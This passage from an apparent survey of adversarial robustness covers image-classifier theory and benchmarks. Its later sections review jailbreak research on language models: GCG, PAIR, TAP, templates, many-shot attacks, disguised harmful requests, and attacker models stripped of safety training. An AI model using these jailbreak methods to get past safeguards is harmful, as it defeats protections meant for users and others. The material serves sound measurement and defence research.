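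The gain is relative, however, since ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels and are still very easy to fool. The proof also requires d to be at least of order k^10, which is ten billion, up to a constant, for ten clusters. Still, the averaging appeared in simulations with d = 3,072.

### When the bias favours robustness

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept clustered data and training without attacks but changed the neuron. Their polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, outputs

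max(0, w · x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output times cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. Setting p to 1 gives ordinary ReLU, and a higher p makes a neuron respond less to inputs poorly aligned with its weights.

If a class has 12 orthogonal clusters, the average direction has a cosine of 1/√12 with each centre. With p = 3, a neuron pointing along the average keeps a twelfth of its ReLU response to each cluster, while a neuron pointing at one centre keeps its full response to that cluster. Early in training, this difference draws neurons towards individual centres instead of the average.

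After scaling, the cluster centres in these results have length 1 and are √2 apart. No classifier can withstand changes of √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between centres. A ReLU network that has learned averages fails at changes of about 1/√k, which is 0.22 for k = 20 clusters. Min and Vidal conjectured that training a pReLU network leads to robustness close to the maximum, and a year later they proved it for p above 2 in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025). Accuracy and robustness don't conflict for these data, because the most accurate possible classifier is almost as robust as any classifier can be.

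The proof requires tight clusters, small initial weights and a squared-error loss. The choice of neuron also matters a great deal. In an experiment with 20 clusters, a four-layer ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all remained fragile. Robustness can be a by-product of ordinary training, but here it depended on a neuron that suited the structure of the data.

There is also some evidence from real images. In Min and Vidal's 2024 tests on odd and even MNIST digits, robust accuracy rose with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not explain the improvement. Another approach is to look for suitable structure in existing networks. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases robustness certificates on approximate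 clusters in the internal representations of pretrained models.

Even when training favours robust networks, it may approach them slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analysed a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two points, −1 and +1. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it. But after t steps the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), because its position is a roughly constant number divided by weights that grow like ln(t). In over 10% of successful runs that number is at least 1, so getting within 0.01 of the best boundary would take more than 10^40 steps.

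Smorodinsky and colleagues call the rate prohibitive, which is true for anyone who needs the exact optimum. But it is weaker evidence of fragility, because a network that misses the best possible margin by a few per cent is still robust. For a common way of setting initial weights, their bound guarantees a shortfall of only about 2% of that margin early in training, and less later.

Adversarial training changes the solution that gradient descent is biased towards. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained on the worst ℓ∞ change to each input. Gradient descent converges towards the direction with the largest margin after the attack, instead of the largest margin on clean data. This is what adversarial training is meant to do, but the result applies only to linear models.

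### Predictive but fragile features

The theorems on implicit bias blame the training method, since robust solutions were available and gradient descent passed them over. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put more of the blame on the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

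E[ y × f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change in the allowed set S:

E[ min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Useful features that fail the second test are called non-robust. The second input value in the earlier training-step example behaves like a non-robust feature, because the attacker could reverse its sign. Standard training does not discourage the use of such features, because they lower the average loss just as other useful features do. A model that ignores them loses useful information, which is one reason robustness can reduce clean accuracy.

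To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 picture, for example of a dog, and choose a wrong class, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until a standard network classifies the picture as a cat.
3. Label the picture "cat" and add it to the new training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

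In one version of the experiment, a fixed rule labelled every dog a cat and every cat a bird. The network trained on these labels still classified 44% of ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If it had learned the visible shapes, it would have got those pictures wrong. Only the tiny adversarial changes linked the training pictures to their new labels, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

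In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the fragile features from the training pictures. They recorded an adversarially trained network's internal activations for each picture, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until it produced the same activations. The resulting pictures mostly contained features that the robust network used. Standard training on them produced a network with good accuracy both with and without attacks. When the researchers used a standard network to build the pictures instead, a network trained on them had almost no robustness.

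*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts a published discussion in which several research groups, some sceptical at first, replicated and largely extended these findings. But non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features. A new network trained on these examples learns nothing useful.

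Both the data and the training method can make a network fragile. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved for real networks, that a network may average several robust features, such as the parts of an object, into one that is predictive but fragile. The fragile feature would then come from how the network learns as much as from the pictures.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another explanation: superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and a change to one disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, both in the toy models and in ResNet18. The ResNet18 result shows that robustness and lower superposition occur together, but it does not show that superposition made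 the network fragile.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that the two accounts fit together. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and they overlap less. On an artificial dataset where the researchers had chosen in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones.

### Smooth fitting and the number of parameters

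A network may also be fragile because it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. A low L guarantees that small changes to the input have small effects. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Their law of robustness states that, up to constants and logarithms,

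L ≥ √(nd/p)

A network can fit n examples with roughly n parameters, but it needs about n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input, to keep L around 1. Here L is the most the output can change per unit of change in the input, and its lower bound is roughly √(nd/p) for a network with p parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so keeping L around 1 takes about 154 million parameters. With a hundredth as many, the formula gives an L of at least 10.

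The argument compares how hard it is to fit noise with how many functions a model can represent:

1. In many dimensions, a smooth function is almost constant over most of the data. The proof assumes this property, called isoperimetry. The chance that the function differs from its average by more than t is at most 2 × exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c depends on the data.
2. Fitting the noise requires outputs that follow random variations in the labels. For one fixed smooth function, the chance of doing this on n examples falls exponentially in nd/L².
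3. A model with p parameters can represent a number of meaningfully different functions that grows exponentially in p, up to a logarithm in the exponent.
4. For at least one of these functions to fit the noise, p must therefore be of order nd/L² or more. Solving for L gives the law.

The CIFAR-10 figures only illustrate how the bound scales. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the original theorem with the square root multiplied by a factor of at most about 1/500 for typical data, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a particular network of this size. The law also applies only to models that fit noise in their labels, so it may not apply to a model that stops training earlier. Its other assumptions can be relaxed. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) weakens the condition on how the data are spread, and *Four Extensions* covers, among other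 cases, models with several outputs and examples that depend on one another.

The law implies that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly, but it does not guarantee that training will find a smooth solution in a large one. Frei and colleagues point out that their theorem holds at any width, so gradient flow can reach a fragile network even when the model has more than enough parameters for a robust one. A larger model can therefore be just as fragile as a smaller one unless something in the data, the architecture or the objective steers training towards a robust solution.

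## Image classifiers trained with and without attacks

The law of robustness leaves open whether ordinary training would produce robust classifiers if networks and datasets were large enough. Image classifiers are a good place to check because researchers have settled on a few fixed budgets, the attacker can see the whole network, and AutoAttack provides a common test. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues keep a public ranking of classifiers on this basis, and they accept stronger attacks from outsiders so that the ranking lists the best available estimate of each network's robustness.

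The ranking includes a few networks trained without attacks. The table below compares them with adversarially trained networks of the same architecture.

| Test | Architecture | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| | | Adversarial | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 94.78% | 0.00% |
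| | | Adversarial | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| | | Adversarial | 64.02% | 34.96% |

The standard networks did not classify a single attacked picture correctly. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, unlike the standard ones, also learned from synthetic pictures, which is probably why one of them beats the standard network on clean pictures as well. All the standard networks here are small compared with current ones, so these results don't show whether larger ones would do better against attacks.

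### 36 models under fixed alterations

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on datasets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match web images with their captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions.

The researchers altered ImageNet pictures in six ways. They shifted colour, contrast or brightness at random, laid two kinds of geometric mask over the pictures, manipulated objects in them, applied the ImageNet-C corruptions, and used artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model misclassifies after the alteration, averaged over the six categories. For test sets with no unaltered originals, the researchers estimated this rate from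 the drop in accuracy on similar pictures.

Larger training sets and larger models both went with lower attack success rates:

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 × log₁₀(training images)

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

Ten times as many images therefore lowered the rate by about 3.2 percentage points on average, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. These effects overlap because developers usually train larger models on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of ten times more parameters was still 12.5. Over the study's whole range, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the predicted rate falls by 13.5 points in the fit to data alone but by only 2 in the joint fit. Neither estimate is precise, because the study covers 36 models that also differ in architecture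 and training method.

The quality of the data seems to matter too. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close after training on about 155 times as many images. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the size of their training sets, which the researchers attribute to noisy web data. For a given CLIP architecture, though, more data almost always helped.

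These results mostly measure robustness to distribution shift. Zimmerli and colleagues used black-box attacks and did not optimise the changes against each model. They also set no limit on the size of a change, so many of the changes are obvious. They left gradient-based attacks to future work.

The masks come closest to real attacks, since they imitate CAPTCHAs. Six people who classified masked pictures scored above 93% even with the heaviest masks, while the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people could identify. A ResNet-50 that the researchers fine-tuned on masked pictures was among the models closest to human accuracy. Without that training, the same architecture did badly even with light masks.

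Croce and colleagues show that accuracy on foggy images can be a poor guide to adversarial robustness. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog, a standard network had 74.4% accuracy, while three adversarially trained networks had between 22.0% and 38.8%. Under AutoAttack, the standard network's accuracy was zero, while the other three had between 49% and 60%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across the CIFAR-10 corruptions.

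### White-box attacks on web-scale models

When the attacker can use gradients, the advantage of web-scale training largely disappears. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP's accuracy on eight datasets, in each case without training on that dataset. Its clean accuracy averaged 61.4%, ranging from 23.9% to 94.0%. After 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 0.0% on all eight.

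CLIP is typical in this respect. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. That left too little difference between the models, so the paper used a weaker combination of the fast gradient sign method and PGD for its main results. This is a reasonable way to rank fragile models, but a high rank may only mean that a model resists weak attacks slightly longer than others.

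DINOv2 is a partial exception. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images that use DINOv2, CLIP or another pretrained network to extract features. White-box PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against the DINOv2 detectors. The paper attributes this to the stability of the features that DINOv2 learns without labels. If this is right, ordinary training has produced some robustness to an optimising attacker.

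But the evidence for this is thin. The detectors only had to tell real pictures from fake ones, a much easier task than choosing among 1,000 categories. PGD may also have failed to find adversarial examples that exist, as it did on several of the defences that Croce and Hein tested. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a failed attack can look like real robustness when only one budget is tested, and recommending tests at several budgets. If accuracy stays high when the budget is large enough to erase the picture, the attack must have failed. An attacker who succeeds 62% of the time is also still a serious problem for a detector.

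The names of test sets can also be misleading. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best results on ImageNet-C among the models it compares, and gives scores on a set labelled "Adversarial". That set contains difficult pictures that other researchers chose in advance, so the scores do not measure robust accuracy.

### CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74%

The record for adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 has risen well above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.71% under AutoAttack with the same budget of 8/255. The table below shows some of the results in between. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width.

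| Year | What was new | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training on PGD attacks | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | The TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network with extra pictures | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Synthetic pictures from better image generators | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
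| 2024 | Network size and data chosen with a scaling law | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

TRADES improved on PGD training by nine points with the same architecture. Most of the later gains came with more data. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists two versions of the WideResNet-70-16 from the same paper. The version trained with extra images had 65.87% robust accuracy, and the other had 57.14%. Progress has also slowed, with the record rising by almost 22 points between the first entry and late 2020 and by about 8 in the following four years.

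After all this work, the best network still gets more than a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, on a dataset where clean accuracy is close to 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more scale would close this gap. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures, using image generators of differing quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. One of them has the form

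L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures, since poor pictures limit what more data can achieve.

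The formula can be used to calculate how best to divide computation between network size and data. For perfect synthetic pictures, the best number of parameters grows as computation to the power 0.48, and the best number of pictures as computation to the power 0.52. Ten times as much computation therefore calls for about three times as many parameters and 3.3 times as many pictures. By this standard, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the data it had. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same total computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more pictures, and it reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

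This success makes the formula credible near the range where the researchers fitted it. They also used it far beyond that range, predicting that even with perfect synthetic pictures and unlimited scale, E stays above zero and robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting that far would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10^21 for the record network. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes the same training method and type of network throughout, though a better method could change the constants.

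### Attacked pictures that no longer show their label

Bartoldson and colleagues' record network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack, but they suspected that some of these were not really errors. Three people from the research team classified the attacked versions of these pictures and then the originals. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions. The people's average accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals.

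The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people who classified it gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. For example, AutoAttack altered one picture of a horse so much that people no longer agreed it showed a horse. Some invalid pictures had become too ambiguous to recognise. In 39% of them, the attack had made the picture look like a different class, and most people chose the same wrong label as the network.

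Such pictures violate the assumption that a change within the budget of 8/255 leaves the correct answer the same. When a picture has only 32 × 32 pixels, a change that small can sometimes alter the correct answer. Leaving out the 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The human test also gives a rough ceiling of 90.46% for accuracy on the full attacked test set. This would be people's average accuracy if they correctly classified all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, and it is very close to the limit that the scaling law predicts. The agreement is suggestive, but the human figure depends on that assumption and comes from three members of the research team. It also only measures how often people recognise pictures altered to fool this particular network, not pictures altered to fool people.

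Tiny changes that fool a standard network are harmless to people, but Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that adversarial examples fool people more often when the attacked network is robust. A likely reason is that robust networks rely more on features that people can see, so an attacker has to alter those features. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) gives some support to this idea, as it found that adversarial fine-tuning made the similarity judgements of CLIP and DINO models agree better with human ones.

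A score of 100% is the wrong target for CIFAR-10 at this budget. The best network is about 17 points below the estimated human level and 26 below a perfect score. Most of the pictures that fooled the network were still valid, so invalid pictures explain only part of its failures.

### Returns to size and data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues were more pessimistic about scale in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They adversarially trained 320 networks of 36 to 266 million parameters on CIFAR-10, varying the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Among the best networks at each level of computation, robust accuracy grew only as computation to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computation would multiply robust accuracy by 10^0.01 ≈ 1.023, raising it from 60% to about 61.4%.

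Debenedetti and colleagues' best network reached 60.14% accuracy. They also followed a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%, but got only 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. They concluded that some leading methods depend on small details of the training set-up.

However, these networks trained on at most one million synthetic images, while the record-setting network of Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computation helped more, and network size mattered more, when they added synthetic images. The small gains they measured from extra computation are therefore partly due to too little data.

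Experiments on ImageNet support this reading. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, introduces AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on web-scale data. Training against strong attacks on full-size images would have taken too much compute, so AdvXL splits training into two stages. The first stage is long and uses small images, usually with one-step PGD attacks. The second is short and uses full-size images with three-step attacks.

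Web pictures have captions but usually no exact labels. AdvXL therefore uses the same type of loss as CLIP, which rewards the network for matching each picture with its own caption and not with the others. The attacker changes the picture to make this matching fail. The caption encoder comes from an existing CLIP-style model and does not change during training.

The next table gives results for vision transformers, a common type of image network, in sizes B (smallest), L and H (largest). Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255.

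| Network | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | With 13 million more | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | With 13 million more and longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | With 13 million more and longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | With 400 million more and longer training | 80.5% | 62.2% |
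| ViT-H | With about 1.3 billion more and longer training | 83.3% | 68.2% |

On ImageNet alone, going from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy. With the larger dataset and longer training, the same step added 2.2 points. More varied data also helped without longer training, with ViT-L gaining 1.4 points from the additional 13 million pictures. The web-scale rows change several things at once, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

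Their largest network, with about a billion parameters, had 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best robust accuracy was 59.6%. The attack succeeded on about 15% of the pictures that the network had classified correctly beforehand.

AdvXL is also the most informative comparison with CLIP, because both models learned from huge collections of captioned web pictures with the same kind of loss. CLIP had 0.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, while AdvXL's largest network had 71.0%. The test datasets and attacks differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Scale made adversarial training much more effective, but it did not give CLIP any measurable robustness without attacks in the training objective.

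### Records after 2024 and newer defences

The RobustBench leaderboard appears to have changed little since 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 98 adversarially trained networks in its main CIFAR-10 category, and the most recent dated from 2024. RobustBench still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% as the best result on CIFAR-10, and 59.68% as the best on ImageNet. Researchers continue to use these older networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for instance, selected 17 classifiers from the top of the ImageNet ranking as of February 2025.

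RobustBench's leaderboard is an incomplete record of the field. AdvXL's 71.0% is more than 11 points above the leaderboard's best ImageNet entry but is not listed. When the leaderboard has no new entries for a while, researchers may still be making progress but not submitting their networks.

Even the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking depends on which attack is used. Bunzel ranks a network with an add-on called MeanSparse as the most robust, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. RobustBench lists what appears to be the same network in second place, at 73.10%. An attack can only overestimate robust accuracy, so if both figures describe the same network, the lower one is safer.

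*MeanSparse* (2024) proposes changing a network's internal features after training to block small variations that an attacker could exploit. The researchers also designed an adaptive attack on the method. This attack was stronger than ordinary PGD, but the method still gave a significant improvement on a small ResNet-18. However, RobustBench lists six larger networks with MeanSparse, and all six have lower robust accuracy than the best network of the same architecture without it.

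A more ambitious claim is that a classifier can become robust without any adversarial training. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed doing this by combining information from several scales of the same image. The researchers tested their networks with AutoAttack, both at its default settings and in a version meant for randomized models. They used 128 test images for quick checks and 1,024 for more detailed ones.

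A network that gets 70% of 128 pictures right could easily score eight points higher or lower on the full test set, which is as much as the CIFAR-10 record rose between late 2020 and 2024. Testing on more pictures would fix this, but AutoAttack would still not be an adaptive attack.

For a related reason, RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness. Croce and colleagues explain that such defences often make gradients less useful to the attacker without making the network much more robust. An attacker who knows how the defence works may get around this, for example by averaging the gradient over many random runs. A high AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for such a defence than for an ordinary adversarially trained network, whose gradients the attack can follow directly.

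## Whether size, capability or reasoning makes language models robust

Scale alone did not make CLIP robust, but there is an argument that language models will be different. Many attacks on them use text that a sensible person would see through. An indirect prompt injection, for example, works only when the model treats instructions in an email or web page as ones it should follow. More capable models make fewer mistakes like this, so they should be harder to attack, and developers could get robustness just by building better models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecast that AI systems will become impossible to jailbreak, but notes that the forecast comes with no empirical evidence.

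In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) describe two common replies to the claim that robustness follows from capability. One is that robustness depends on rare worst cases, while capability mostly concerns typical ones. Similarly, intelligent people are still vulnerable to poison, and resistance to poison would not make them more intelligent. The other is that attackers improve along with defenders. Ren and colleagues call the arguments on both sides dubious, because they think only measurement can settle the question.

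### Attacks that do not need a misunderstanding

The argument assumes that attacks exploit misunderstanding. That is a fair description of most prompt injections, but some jailbreaks work on models that understand the prompt. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had a language model disguise harmful requests. It rewrote a request for help keeping dangerous plans secret as a request for an educational comparison of privacy tools. A model that answers the new request has not misread it, because the information has both harmless and harmful uses and nothing in the prompt shows which the user intends.

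Other attacks work better on more capable models. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour and relies on the model to continue the pattern. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attacks were often more successful on larger models. In *HarmBench*, a standard test of jailbreaks, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that attempts to extract copyrighted text succeeded more often on the largest models. They suspect that the smaller models couldn't reproduce the text.

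### Tests that follow capability and tests that do not

Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on several robustness tests follow general capability. They scored 26 chat models on capability using the weighted combination of 12 knowledge and reasoning benchmarks that best captured the differences between models, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each robustness test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. A higher test score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means the more capable models tended to be less robust.

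| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions about whether one statement follows from another, chosen because they fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions altered to fool earlier models | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar questions with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 prompt templates that people wrote | −31.4% |
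| TAP | Jailbreaks that an attacking language model wrote and refined | −42.8% |
| GCG | Token strings found with gradients | −28.4% |

The first three tests are fixed sets of questions that fooled older models. For a newer model they are mostly difficult questions, so they measure average skill. AdvGLUE's correlation is close to the 61.7% that Ren and colleagues found for the ordinary versions of its tasks, which suggests the attacks add little to what the test measures. Image classifiers show the same split. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, while the correlation for accuracy under PGD was −41.8% among adversarially trained classifiers.

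A developer could therefore cite rising ANLI scores as evidence that better models are more robust, although the same models may be no harder to jailbreak. But the negative correlations are weak evidence that capability makes models fragile. With 26 models, a rank correlation must be at least about 39% from zero to be unlikely to arise by chance, and TAP is the only jailbreak test whose correlation is that large. The models had also received different amounts of safety training. Llama 2 7B Chat, for example, has a low capability score but was among the most robust models that Mazeika and colleagues tested.

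### Size without safety training

The cleanest test of the capability argument compares models that differ in size but have had no safety training. Howe and colleagues did this with ten Pythia models, all pretrained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. They turned the models into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on six tasks. Two tasks were detecting spam and judging whether film reviews were positive, two used human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and two were simple comparisons of words or passwords. The main attack was GCG, which optimised ten added tokens separately for each input.

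Support for the capability argument varied by task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 123.7 million. Size made no clear difference on WordLength, where the model has to say whether the first word of a prompt is longer than the second.

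WordLength also shows the gap between average and worst-case skill. The largest model had a clean accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 87.6% for the smallest, but was no harder to attack. Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple attacks show the same gap more strikingly.

The results for Qwen2.5, a newer model family, were just as mixed. Howe and colleagues tested base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the tasks. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and there was no obvious trend on helpfulness. The differences between sizes were generally smaller than for Pythia, perhaps partly because the range of sizes was narrower. The researchers also suspect that Qwen2.5's huge pretraining dataset contributed. Much of that data came from larger models, which could have narrowed the gap between small and large ones.

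Larger models took more computation to attack. For Pythia, the attacker needed more rounds of search to reach a given success rate on a larger model. For Qwen2.5, the number of rounds was similar across sizes, but each round took more computation on a larger model. More computation steadily raised the attacker's success rate at every model size.

These experiments are strong evidence against a general rule that larger models are more robust, because one clear exception refutes it. They are weaker evidence about the most capable current models, which are much larger and do far more than sort text into two classes.

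### Size after safety training

Comparisons of released chat models also reflect the safety training most have had. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict, because a company may give its best model the most safety training or may concentrate on other things.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by comparing models within the same family. Across six families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between size and robustness. Robustness differed greatly between families, and they concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. Their results contradicted earlier work suggesting that larger models were harder to attack. They also differ from those of Howe and colleagues, who found that robustness rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 Instruct family. However, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 55.6% of harmful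 requests even without an attack, while the largest refused 98.1%, so the models differed in how well they had learned to refuse as well as in size.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) separate the two factors better in *Risk Under Pressure*. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct, and also Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They used GCG, PAIR and a template attack, which puts the request into ready-made disguises such as role-play. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

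| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after preference optimisation | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

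Size helped against GCG but made almost no difference to the two attacks that need less compute. Training made a much bigger difference across the stages of Tulu 3, whose size stayed the same. The base model never learned to refuse, so its 100% attack success rate mostly reflects ordinary compliance. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers made the model much more robust, and the next two stages undid part of the gain. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that such rewards can make careful refusals a lower priority, which would mean that training for capability can reduce robustness.

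They also measured the computation an attacker needs to reach a 50% success rate. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters increased it 20-fold for GCG and 2.8-fold for templates. But most of the GCG increase comes from running a larger model. GCG runs the target more than 100 times per step, and the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so the attacker needed only about a third more steps. The extra computation may still deter some attackers, but it does not mean the larger model is 20 times better at recognising an attack. Ten steps is also a short GCG run, as Howe and colleagues used up to 128 in some of their experiments.

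Safety work can quickly change how robust a model is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described two models released six months apart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. One took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of harmful request. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it examined. It also found that safeguards varied hugely between providers and between types of request. General capability is a poor explanation for the variation between types of request, because the same model receives them all. More likely, developers chose to protect against some types more than others.

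### Stronger attackers

Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from 22 open models, using about 1,500 harmful examples, so that most could serve as attackers. They then tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target with four kinds of jailbreak, allowing up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning.

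More capable models were better attackers, with average success rising almost linearly with their exam scores. More capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. Success fell gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, and then steeply once the target was ahead. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × gap

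where p is the attack success rate, the gap is the attacker's capability minus the target's, and a and b are constants for that target. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by the same factor.

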